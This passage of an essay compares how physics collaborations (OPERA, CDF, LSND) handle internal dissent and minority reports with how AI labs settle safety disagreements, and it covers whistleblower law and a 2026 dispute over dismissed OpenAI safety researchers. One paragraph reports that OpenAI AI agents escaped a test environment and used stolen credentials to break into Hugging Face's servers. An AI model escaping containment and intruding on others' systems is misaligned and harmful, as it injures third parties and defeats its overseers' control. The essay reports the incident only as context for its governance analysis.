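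OPERA still had to show that the connection had been loose while it was collecting data. *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?* (Strassler, 2012) describes how it did so using LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. Over five years, some 300 muons from cosmic rays had passed through both detectors, and each detector had recorded the time. The difference between the two clocks had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in mid-2008 and stayed at the new value until OPERA fixed the fibre. After the correction, the neutrinos in the original data were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) reports an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

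Most of those muons had already passed through both detectors when OPERA announced its result in September 2011. Comparing OPERA's existing data with LVD's could have exposed the problem then, but the dissenters are not known to have requested that check.

It is hard to say whether their other request, for timing based on charge, would have exposed the error. If those measurements relied on the same clock, they would have contained it too, but people carefully measuring cables might well have found the loose fibre.

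According to a *Science* report quoted in a reader's comment under Strassler's post, unnamed scientists said that a few persistent researchers found the problem during tests that OPERA's leaders had at first opposed. Another source told *Science* that some members had wanted to recheck the measurement before the journal submission in November, but that the scientific management resisted. These claims are anonymous and come from a bitter dispute. If they are accurate, the error came to light because some members kept arguing inside the collaboration. The reports do not say whether these were the same people who had refused to sign.

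### The no-confidence votes

OPERA made the two faults public on 22 February 2012, more than two months after finding them. At the end of March, its collaboration board voted on motions of no confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator who had led the measurement.

Sixteen group leaders voted against OPERA's two leaders and 13 voted for them, with several abstentions, according to *OPERA leaders step down* (Cold Facts, 2012), a repost of a *Science* report. The votes against them were 55% of those cast, a figure also given in Commissariat's *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*. Removal required two thirds, or 20 of the 29 votes, so both men could have stayed under the rules, but they resigned. A two-thirds requirement protects leaders from a narrow majority, but it is difficult to run a collaboration when more than half of the voting group leaders want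 you to leave.

The objections went beyond the mistake itself. According to Cold Facts, critics of Ereditato disliked his management, while critics of Autiero focused on the measurement. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had not signed the original preprint, told Physics World that many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear to the media that the results were preliminary. Cartwright, however, considers both the preprint and the CERN seminar cautiously worded.

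### Was it right to release the result early?

Ereditato always maintained that OPERA was right to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then look for an effect that might explain it. Cartwright largely agrees, partly because physicists gossip and a secret of this size would not have lasted. CDF's leaks and the blog rumours before OPERA's announcement support this. Without a careful paper, the result might have spread as a rumour instead.

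Hagner had already given the main reply in October 2011: "There are so many things that people outside can't check." She thought the collaboration had to check them itself before publishing.

Both arguments turned out to be partly right. Outsiders were good at showing that the result was probably wrong. For example, in 1987 astronomers had detected neutrinos from an exploding star 156,000 light years away about three hours before its light arrived. If those neutrinos had outpaced light by as much as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived almost four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, also used CERN's short pulses to time neutrinos from the same beam. It found that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with errors of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds.

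But outsiders did not find the fault, because finding it required access to the fibre. Theorists wrote dozens of papers, and most of these theorists assumed that the effect was real. Cartwright knows of nobody who identified the exact source of the fault in advance.

Early release worked tolerably well because other people could repeat the measurement and a wrong answer about neutrinos harmed little except reputations. Hagner's argument is much stronger when outsiders can't repeat a measurement, as ICARUS did, or when a mistake could do damage before anybody finds it.

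### Could outsiders read the missing names?

Missing names in an author list are easy to overlook. *Discovery of a New Particle?*, a post on Peter Woit's physics blog, at first said that the entire collaboration had signed off on the CDF paper, then added that members could drop their names and that somebody should perhaps check the list. People who knew the experiment could see at once that names were missing. A commenter under Orzel's *Fermilab Discovers… Something. Maybe* pointed out that the paper had 400 signatures instead of the usual 600, and took this as a sign of massive opposition.

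Inferring more from an author list requires comparing papers, and the inferences can be wrong. The universities of Oxford, Liverpool and Yale are missing from CDF's 2008 paper but appear on the 2011 follow-up, as does Lancaster, which suggests that they objected to one paper and not to the whole line of research. Brandeis University signed in 2008 but not in 2011. It may have objected to the later paper or left CDF, and the list doesn't show which.

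The number of missing names can also exaggerate or understate the disagreement. When a whole group stays off a paper, its junior members may be following their leader, so 200 missing names do not represent 200 independent judgements. Conversely, Dorigo's name is on the 2008 paper, although he said at the time that he was sceptical of the result.

Accounts conflict over how many OPERA members did not sign and how many of them later did. Physics World reported that about 10 senior members did not sign in September. The Manitoban's *Up to speed* (2011) puts the total at 15, and reports that four of them signed the November version but four others dropped off. Autiero said that most of the dissenters had come on board. Ereditato told the *New York Times* that "They all signed" (Overbye, 2011, *Scientists Report Second Sighting of Faster-Than-Light Neutrinos*).

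In both cases the public learned the dissenters' reasons because journalists asked for them. A missing name can make readers wonder why someone didn't sign, but they can't learn the reason from it. If an AI lab let employees take their names off a system card, readers probably wouldn't know why they had done so unless the employees could also explain themselves.

A more informative account of the CDF disagreement eventually came from outside the collaboration. In 2010 the *European Physical Journal C* published the paper with an editor's critical comment and CDF's reply (Bethke, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2010, *Comments and Reply on "Study of multi-muon events"*). The journal does this only for exceptionally interesting papers on which authors and referees cannot agree. Readers could then compare the arguments, which is also the purpose of a minority report.

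### Why famous cases mislead

The CDF and OPERA cases are famous because the claims were sensational and did not hold up. If 20 physicists leave their names off a routine paper that turns out to be correct, no magazine reports it. These two cases therefore don't show that a result is wrong whenever many members refuse to sign.

Suppose a noticeable number of members refuse to sign each of 50 papers, and 5 of the papers are wrong. If only 2 of those 5 become famous, someone who knows only the famous cases will think the dissenters are always right, when they are right one time in ten. Nobody appears to have collected the real figures.

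The dissenters were also likely to be right whatever their reasons. Woit notes in his post that in the previous 30 years, essentially every claim by an accelerator experiment to have found physics beyond the accepted theory had turned out to be mistaken. Someone who refused to sign any such paper, without reading it, would almost always have been right. Being right about CDF and OPERA is therefore weak evidence that the dissenters noticed something their colleagues missed.

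Both papers also reported surprising results, so the doubters were defending what nearly all physicists already believed. But an employee who doubts an AI lab's safety claim is usually questioning a reassuring conclusion that most colleagues may want to be true. Neither case shows how well a refusal to sign works under those conditions.

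## Should the minority publish its own report?

The dissenters at CDF and OPERA took their names off a paper. In 1995 James Hill, a graduate student on the LSND experiment at Los Alamos in New Mexico, went further and published his own paper. He had analysed the same data as his colleagues and disagreed with their conclusion, and his paper let readers compare his reasons with the majority's.

### LSND's two papers

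LSND's detector was a tank holding 167 tons of mineral oil, about 30 metres from a source of muon antineutrinos. Neutrinos come in three types, electron, muon and tau, and each has an antimatter counterpart. The collaboration wanted to know whether some of the muon antineutrinos turned into electron antineutrinos on their way to the tank. Such a change would show that neutrinos have mass, but the accepted theory of the time assumed they had none.

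When an electron antineutrino hits a proton in the oil, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron gives off light immediately. A few hundred microseconds later, another proton captures the neutron, releasing a gamma ray of known energy. LSND therefore looked for a flash followed by such a gamma ray. With its strictest criteria, it found 9 of these events, compared with about 2 expected from known background. An excess that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

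Three of the roughly 40 members considered removing their names because they worried that too many of the candidate events came from stray particles that had slipped through gaps in the shield around the tank. The shield registered incoming cosmic rays so that analysts could discard the events those rays caused, but it did not cover the bottom. The candidate events were also spread rather unevenly through the tank. Contamination by stray particles would be a systematic error, so the small probability of a chance surplus did not rule it out.

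In April 1995 *Physical Review Letters* received the majority's paper and Hill's at almost the same time. Hill's preprint, *Results from the LSND Neutrino Oscillation Search* (1995), reported 5 events against an expected background of 6.2, so he saw no surplus. The editors returned both papers and suggested that the collaboration resolve its disagreement. By June, further analysis had satisfied two of the three doubters but not Hill. The journal published both papers later that year.

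Hill's paper had become more cautious by then. Its new title, *An alternative analysis of the LSND neutrino oscillation search data on ν̄μ→ν̄e*, made clear this was not the collaboration's own result. The abstract now also mentioned a possible signal at the edge of the detector's sensitivity.

The Particle Data Group's *Other neutrino mixing results*, part of a standard reference work on particles, still lists both papers. A note on the majority's result refers readers to Hill for a different interpretation, and a note on Hill's paper says he found no evidence of the effect, contrary to the rest of the collaboration.

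The listing also shows that the two papers disagreed less than their counts suggest. How readily one type of neutrino turns into another depends partly on the difference between the squares of their masses. Assuming the types mix as strongly as possible, the majority put this difference between 0.048 and 0.090 square electronvolts, while Hill concluded only that it was below 0.07. He found no evidence of the effect, but his limit still allowed about half of the majority's range.

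Hill could write his paper because he had the data. According to his preprint, the work was part of his PhD thesis, and he thanked the LSND members with whom he had done most of it. Under the rules ATLAS had in 2020, a student could have put such an analysis in a thesis but not in a journal.

The dispute came at a bad time for LSND. In *A Thousand Eyes* (Louis, Sandberg and colleagues, 1997), three LSND physicists recall that the results reached the front page of the *New York Times* before other physicists could see them, while the experiment was at risk of losing its funding. Rumours that several members had doubts "did not help". But such rumours can spread without a minority report, and a signed paper at least gives outsiders an argument to examine. LSND also survived the dispute and kept collecting data until 1998.

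Louis and colleagues add that the team put the odds of its results being wrong at 1 in 1,000. That figure assumes LSND had estimated the background correctly, which the dissenters doubted, so the team seems to have fallen into a confusion that is also common with five sigma.

### Was Hill right?

The majority kept its claim in LSND's final analysis. *Evidence for Neutrino Oscillations from the Observation of Electron Anti-neutrinos* (2001) reported a surplus of 87.9 events, with a statistical error of 22.4 and a systematic error of 6.0. Combining these errors in the same way as OPERA's gives 23.2, so the surplus was 3.8 sigma. It fitted badly with other measurements unless there was a fourth, "sterile" type of neutrino that is not affected by the weak nuclear force.

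Other experiments disagreed with LSND and sometimes with each other. KARMEN, a similar experiment with its detector closer to the neutrino source, found 15 events where it expected 15.8 from background. Fermilab built MiniBooNE to resolve the disagreement, and Physics Today's *new result contradicts troubling old evidence of neutrino oscillation at small distances* reported that its first results contradicted LSND. MiniBooNE later found a 4.8-sigma surplus of its own, though its detector could mistake photons for electrons.

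Outsiders also re-examined LSND's analysis. *Revisiting the 'LSND anomaly' I* (2011) describes how they worked without inside information and came to see this as an advantage, because they had to reproduce each step independently. In *Revisiting the 'LSND anomaly' II* (2011), they argue that the 3.8-sigma significance cannot be upheld.

*Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE* (2025) excludes, at 95% confidence, the most popular explanation for the surplus, which is that a single light sterile neutrino caused the LSND and MiniBooNE results. With only one beam, some electron neutrinos might have disappeared while others appeared, leaving the total unchanged. The MicroBooNE collaboration therefore used two beams, one with 0.57% electron neutrinos and the other with 4.6%, so that the two effects could not cancel in both.

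This still leaves the surplus unexplained. *Neutrino Anomalies and Tensions* (Barčot, Serao and Capolupo, 2026) stresses that MicroBooNE's results do not exclude every possible origin. JSNS², an experiment in Japan, is repeating LSND's method with better equipment. *First results from the search for an excess of ν̄e events* (Lee, Ajimura and colleagues, 2026) reports that JSNS² saw 2 events, with 2.3 expected from background. If LSND was right, the expected total would be about 3.4. An experiment that expects 3.4 events will see 2 or fewer about a third of the time, so this result is only weak evidence against LSND. The analysis uses less than a fifth of the data JSNS² has collected.

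After three decades, Hill's judgment that there was no evidence of oscillation looks wiser than the majority's claim. But nobody has shown that the surplus came through the gaps in the shield, and the true explanation might be one that neither side considered.

### The argument for minority reports

The philosopher Haixin Dang argues in *Minority Reports* (2023) that scientists who cannot reach a consensus should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. Dang points out that a dissenter could then explain her objection and keep the credit for her work, instead of taking her name off the paper.

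Dang's main concern is that consensus hides information. A group with varied views tends to retreat to whatever everybody can accept. For example, the UN climate panel's Fourth Assessment Report left out how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, because the scientists who wrote it could not agree on the amount. The projected rise was well below what scientists later observed. A reader could not tell how many of them had expected something much worse. A text that everybody accepts can therefore understate a danger, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

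Reporting only the majority's view avoids some of this retreat but still hides the minority's reasons. Dang prefers the practice of the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish dissents, and concurring opinions when they agree with a ruling for different reasons. She quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing improved a draft majority opinion as much as an impressive dissent. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk expects the possibility of public dissent to make scientific committees more careful about how certain they claim to be.

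If the minority could publish its own report, much of the benefit would come before publication. Authors who know that a colleague may publish an objection have a good reason to address it first. LSND's extra analysis in the spring of 1995 fits this, since it satisfied two of the doubters. But the doubters had also talked of removing their names, and the journal had sent the paper back, so the extra analysis can't be attributed to Hill's rival paper alone.

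### Objections

One objection is that public disagreement will damage a group's cohesion. Dang replies that the damage is worse when dissenters have to leave. Her evidence comes from the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 psychology laboratories tested whether people's facial expressions influence their emotions. The organisers recruited both supporters and critics of the idea and promised to publish any substantial dissent as a supplement to the paper. They later reported that this had made members confident of getting credit even if they could not resolve a major disagreement. This is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own view, and the group never had to cope with a dissent because nobody wrote one.

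Scientists could instead describe their disagreements in the main paper. Dang agrees that this is better when it works, and would keep minority reports for cases where it doesn't. But the majority has to approve the main text, so a dissenter's objection may be weaker there than if she had written it herself.

A third worry is that minority reports will publicise fringe views. Dang thinks this is unlikely if members respond to reasons and care about the truth, and she expects the group's discussions to separate legitimate dissent from the rest. This is one of her weaker replies, because if the majority decides which dissent is legitimate, it can reject objections because it has failed to understand them.

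An outside referee could make that decision instead. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, describes a case in which a researcher demanded that a journal retract a paper because only a minority of a collaboration had signed it. The paper's author said the researcher claimed a "veto right" over publications by 25 scientists at five universities. The journal kept the paper but invited the researcher to write a critical comment, and the author replied to it. An independent referee then told the researcher to cut the unnecessary remarks and concentrate on the science. COPE's advisers thought this was a fair way to air the debate, and said the journal could refuse a comment that lacked sufficient technical merit. Such a referee can filter out bad arguments without giving the majority control, but may not be able to check a claim about unpublished data.

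The risk Dang takes most seriously is that special interests will use minority reports to cast doubt on sound conclusions, as the tobacco industry did with research on smoking. She would require dissenters to sign their reports so that readers can see who is behind them. She also concedes that minority reports may not suit a group that special interests have already captured. But signing exposes junior members to the people they are criticising. In an AI lab, the commercial interest would more often be on the majority's side.

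Even honest dissent may reduce public trust. Dang cites evidence that modest amounts of scientific disagreement weaken support for environmental policy. She answers that minority reports are meant to inform reasonable readers, not to persuade people who reject science. That is a fair answer for a specialist journal, but some people will learn about disagreement in a safety report only from a headline.

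### Why do so few people write one?

Minority reports have been rare so far, though readers might face a great many if every group could publish one. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran expert panels to assess disputed medical questions, and the panels could add a minority report. According to Dang, they produced more than 160 consensus statements and only three minority reports. The Many Smiles Collaboration produced no minority reports.

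These figures are better evidence that minority reports won't become too numerous than that they are worth allowing. Reports may be rare because the option works, since a majority that wants to avoid public dissent may change its text until the doubters are satisfied. Something like this may have happened at Many Smiles, where the remaining disagreements were small enough to describe in the paper. But members may also keep quiet because writing a report takes time and can upset colleagues, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of reports alone.

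The Supreme Court's history suggests that custom matters a great deal. Its judges usually decided unanimously until the 1940s, but now most of their decisions are divided. The judges could write dissents in both periods, so having that option is unlikely to be the only cause of the change. Dang also notes that scientists are still under strong pressure to reach a consensus.

A confidential poll would help show whether the lack of a minority report reflects agreement. Suppose 100 members approve a statement and nobody writes a minority report. If two of them privately doubt the statement, the silence mostly reflects agreement. If 30 doubt it, something is discouraging them from speaking. Collaborations could run such a poll easily enough, since LIGO and Virgo polled their members while preparing the paper on their 2015 discovery. Collaborations could also record which passages were changed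 after somebody threatened to dissent.

It is also hard to know whether minority reports help. NIH panels produced only three in 36 years, too few to show whether panels with a dissent reached better conclusions than those without one.

### How a vote can hide the reasons

A group can also avoid minority reports by voting and publishing the result. But a vote on the conclusion may conceal why people voted as they did. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether an experiment has found a new effect. They agree that it has if the shield kept out stray particles and the analysts estimated the remaining background correctly. They vote as follows:

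| Reviewer | Did the shield work? | Is the background estimate right? | Has the experiment found a new effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three reviewers accept the shield, two accept the background estimate, and two reject the conclusion that follows from them. The majority's positions are therefore inconsistent, even though each reviewer's own positions are consistent.

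If the reviewers vote only on the conclusion, they reject the claim, and readers never learn that B and C disagree about what is wrong. If they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, they accept a claim that most of them think is mistaken. Whoever chooses the voting procedure therefore decides the outcome. Separate signed opinions would show readers both objections, and that two of the three reviewers reject each one.

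In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that there is no general way around this problem. When claims are logically connected, as these are, no voting procedure can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of views, as long as each member is consistent
- count every member equally
- apply the same rule to every claim, based only on what members think of that claim
- always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

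A group has to give up at least one of these. For example, if one person decides everything, the answers are consistent, but the members do not count equally.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose ten reviewers vote and a claim needs 75% support. Two reject the premise about the shield, two others reject the premise about the background estimate, and the remaining six accept both. Each premise passes with 80% support, but the conclusion has only 60%, so the paper would include both premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it would leave a collaboration of thousands with very little to publish.

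Dang proposed a different answer in earlier work with the philosophers Liam Bright and Remco Heesen. Their proposal drops the requirement that the procedure work for every combination of views. A paper should make a claim only if a majority of its authors support it, and the group should not publish if the claims with majority support contradict each other. The authors should discuss the claims thoroughly first, but they do not have to hold a formal vote. If they want to check that each claim has majority support, they can circulate a list of the paper's main claims, ask everyone to vote on each one and edit the draft accordingly.

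Under this rule, A, B and C in the example could not publish, but they would know which question to discuss next. The rule suits a physics paper, which can wait, better than a decision with a deadline. The three philosophers also accept that scientists may sign a paper containing claims they reject, as long as most of their co-authors support those claims. Readers then can't tell who doubts which claim unless the doubters can say so somewhere, as Dang's later proposal would allow.

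### One voice or several?

The large collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider settle their disagreements internally and then publish a single conclusion. Galison and colleagues recommend that the next-generation Event Horizon Telescope, which would add ten or more sites to the existing network, not enforce consensus from the top. They think that carefully publicising partial dissent would make the collaboration's conclusions more credible.

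They acknowledge that speaking with a single voice gives members a strong group identity, helps a collaboration raise money for a shared purpose and makes the work efficient. The public is also more likely to accept a claim when scientists agree, and politicians and lobbyists often exploit disagreement to undermine scientific findings.

Agreement can be good evidence too. If three reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, and larger groups will do better still. But as with separate analysis teams, this works only if the judgements are independent, so a member who agrees because the rules demand it adds no evidence. Galison and colleagues warn that enforced consensus can create a false appearance of agreement and discourage members from exploring rival hypotheses.

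The contrast between the two models is not absolute. Galison and colleagues mention a study of more than 20,000 emails from a major particle physics collaboration, which found that communication among its members was less hierarchical than in most such networks, despite its formal structure. A collaboration can argue freely in private and still publish only one view, which keeps outsiders from seeing the argument.

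That loss matters less when another team can check the result. If ATLAS makes a mistake, for example, CMS may expose it. No other instrument can make the Event Horizon Telescope's measurements, so dissent within the collaboration may be the only informed dissent, which makes it more valuable to readers. An AI lab that tests a model nobody else can use is in much the same position.

The plan for the next-generation telescope is still a proposal. Galison and colleagues suggest an elected scientific council, an ethics committee and a charter with rules for resolving conflicts, and describe these as the start of a conversation. They do not specify when a minority could publish its own report, who would referee it or whether the minority could use the collaboration's data.

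## How do AI labs settle safety disagreements now?

James Hill could publish his objection to LSND's result because he had the data and a journal accepted his paper. An employee who thinks an AI model is unsafe usually has to win the argument inside the company, because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published rules on who decides whether to release a model.

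### OpenAI: advisers recommend, executives decide

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

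OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. The company decides in advance which scores may mean that a model has reached a threshold, much as physicists fix their method before unblinding. But the decision also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so people can still argue about what counts after they have seen the results.

Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to misuse the model. The framework treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This gives some support to a member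 who suspects that the testers missed something.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write another report, this one on the safeguards. It covers how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the evidence. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on all its recommendations.

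OpenAI's advisory group does much the same job as a physics collaboration's internal review committee, but it can only advise, whereas an ATLAS Editorial Board can decide that an analysis is not worth publishing. Under the framework, the group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, but a member who wants to delay a release may therefore have to show that no milder measure would work.

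The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's leadership. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, according to Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee around the same time, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. These changes made the committee more independent of the executives it supervises, but company leadership briefs it on the safety tests. The committee may not learn of a dispute among the advisers unless somebody writes to it directly or the executives who overruled them mention it.

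In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with Californian and European law. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. These conditions could be very useful to a dissenter. For example, if the justification assumes that monitors catch nearly all attempts at misuse, an employee who finds that they miss half has a strong reason to reopen the decision.

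OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the old version to Astra, its most capable model at the time.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic first asked internal teams and outside experts for comments. If the two decided to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report behind it and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The trust's members have no financial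 stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board.

An objection could therefore reach people above the two decision-makers in time for them to act on it. But the policy did not require the board or the trust to approve the release, and it did not specify what they should do if the comments were mostly negative. Anthropic has since moved to a third version of the policy, which may handle this differently.

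Google DeepMind relies on councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets warning levels below them. When a model reached a warning level, the February 2025 version called for a response plan and named three bodies that might approve it: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The text joined them with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which would decide in a given case. A model that had reached a critical level could not go into general release until the "appropriate corporate governance body" found its safety case adequate.

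The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with these 2025 versions of the other two.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Testing staff, with comments from internal teams and outside experts | Testing staff, who prepare a safety case |
| Who decides? | Company leadership | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | A company council, not always the same one |
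| Who can stop a release? | Leadership; the board and its Safety and Security Committee can delay it | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The council that reviews the safety case |
| Must anyone record dissent? | OpenAI documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning; that clause does not mention dissent | No separate rule, but internal comments go with the decision | No rule |
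| Who sees the record? | Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation | Board and trust see the comments; staff see summaries of the reports | Not specified |
| How can staff report a breach? | Through the company's Raising Concerns Policy | Anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the report concerns the officer | Not covered in the framework |

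### What happens to an objection

OpenAI promises to document the "decision and reasoning" of its Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't explicitly require a record of dissent. Suppose the group had seven members, and four wanted to release a model while three thought the testers had too little time on the hardest tasks. A note explaining only the four members' reasons would meet the requirement. An employee who later asked for a summary might see only the recommendation. LIGO's draft rules for papers go further, because they require objections and their resolution to be recorded in the same shared list.

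The channels for staff are mainly for reporting breaches. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation", and the company promises to track and investigate possible violations. This suits an employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test. It is less clear how it helps one who agrees that everyone followed the steps but thinks they reached the wrong answer. Physics collaborations spend most of their review time on disagreements of this kind, over evidence or how much risk is acceptable.

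Employees may also be afraid to use these channels. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, warns that reporting internally may increase the personal risk. It cites research which found that people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up about 95% of the retaliation cases even if outside reporting is just as dangerous. The figure does show that people who report to their own employer can still face retaliation.

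### The 2024 letter and the laws since

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted researchers to be free to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels have failed.

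The letter came out during a row over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promised not to criticise the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers both the letter and OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said the company had accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment. A very similar argument broke out in 2026.

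Some of what the letter asked for is now law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the developer has violated this law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. A catastrophic risk is broadly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

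The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

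SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered. Covered employees are protected only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Other whistleblower laws may help in some of these cases, but SB 53 does not provide the right to warn the public that the 2024 letter asked for.

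From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That law protects people who report inside the company or to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, those who go public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, in which signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture".

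The code's examples of such a culture are closer to practice in physics collaborations than anything in the labs' own rules. In these examples, staff can challenge decisions about serious risks, and they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys would help show whether silence means agreement. But a company could meet the commitment in other ways. The code also asks companies to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they made the decision, so European regulators may learn more about a disputed release than the public does.

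### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

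The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

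OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not say publicly what they were.

The letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak had kept in close contact with METR. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies as the work went on. Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they then stood.
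- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still check for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He believed that senior people supported this, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

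The three also deny leaking information to a news site that had reported on Astra's design. They say rumours circulated about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, but that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they could not respond.

The two sides dispute whether Korbak's contact with METR was the reason for his dismissal, as well as whether he did anything wrong. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

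OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" also conflicts with Korbak's account of policies that were still taking shape. Both could be partly true, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule against sharing confidential information without having worked out what staff could tell an evaluator it had invited in. Checking this would require seeing the policies and the messages, and OpenAI has published neither.

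Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied such allegations. The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers' account is detailed and signed, but both they and OpenAI have an interest in the outcome, and OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not discussing former employees.

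The dismissals could still make other staff more cautious, whatever the real reason was. Employees who believe the researchers' account will worry about speaking to evaluators. Those who believe OpenAI's may also worry, because they know that a serious violation occurred but not which conduct to avoid. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help in either case.

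According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition before the dismissals called Pacing the Frontier, named after a term Wang had coined. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, so the petition can't show how many people would speak up about a particular model.

### Phone checks, Congress and embedded assessors

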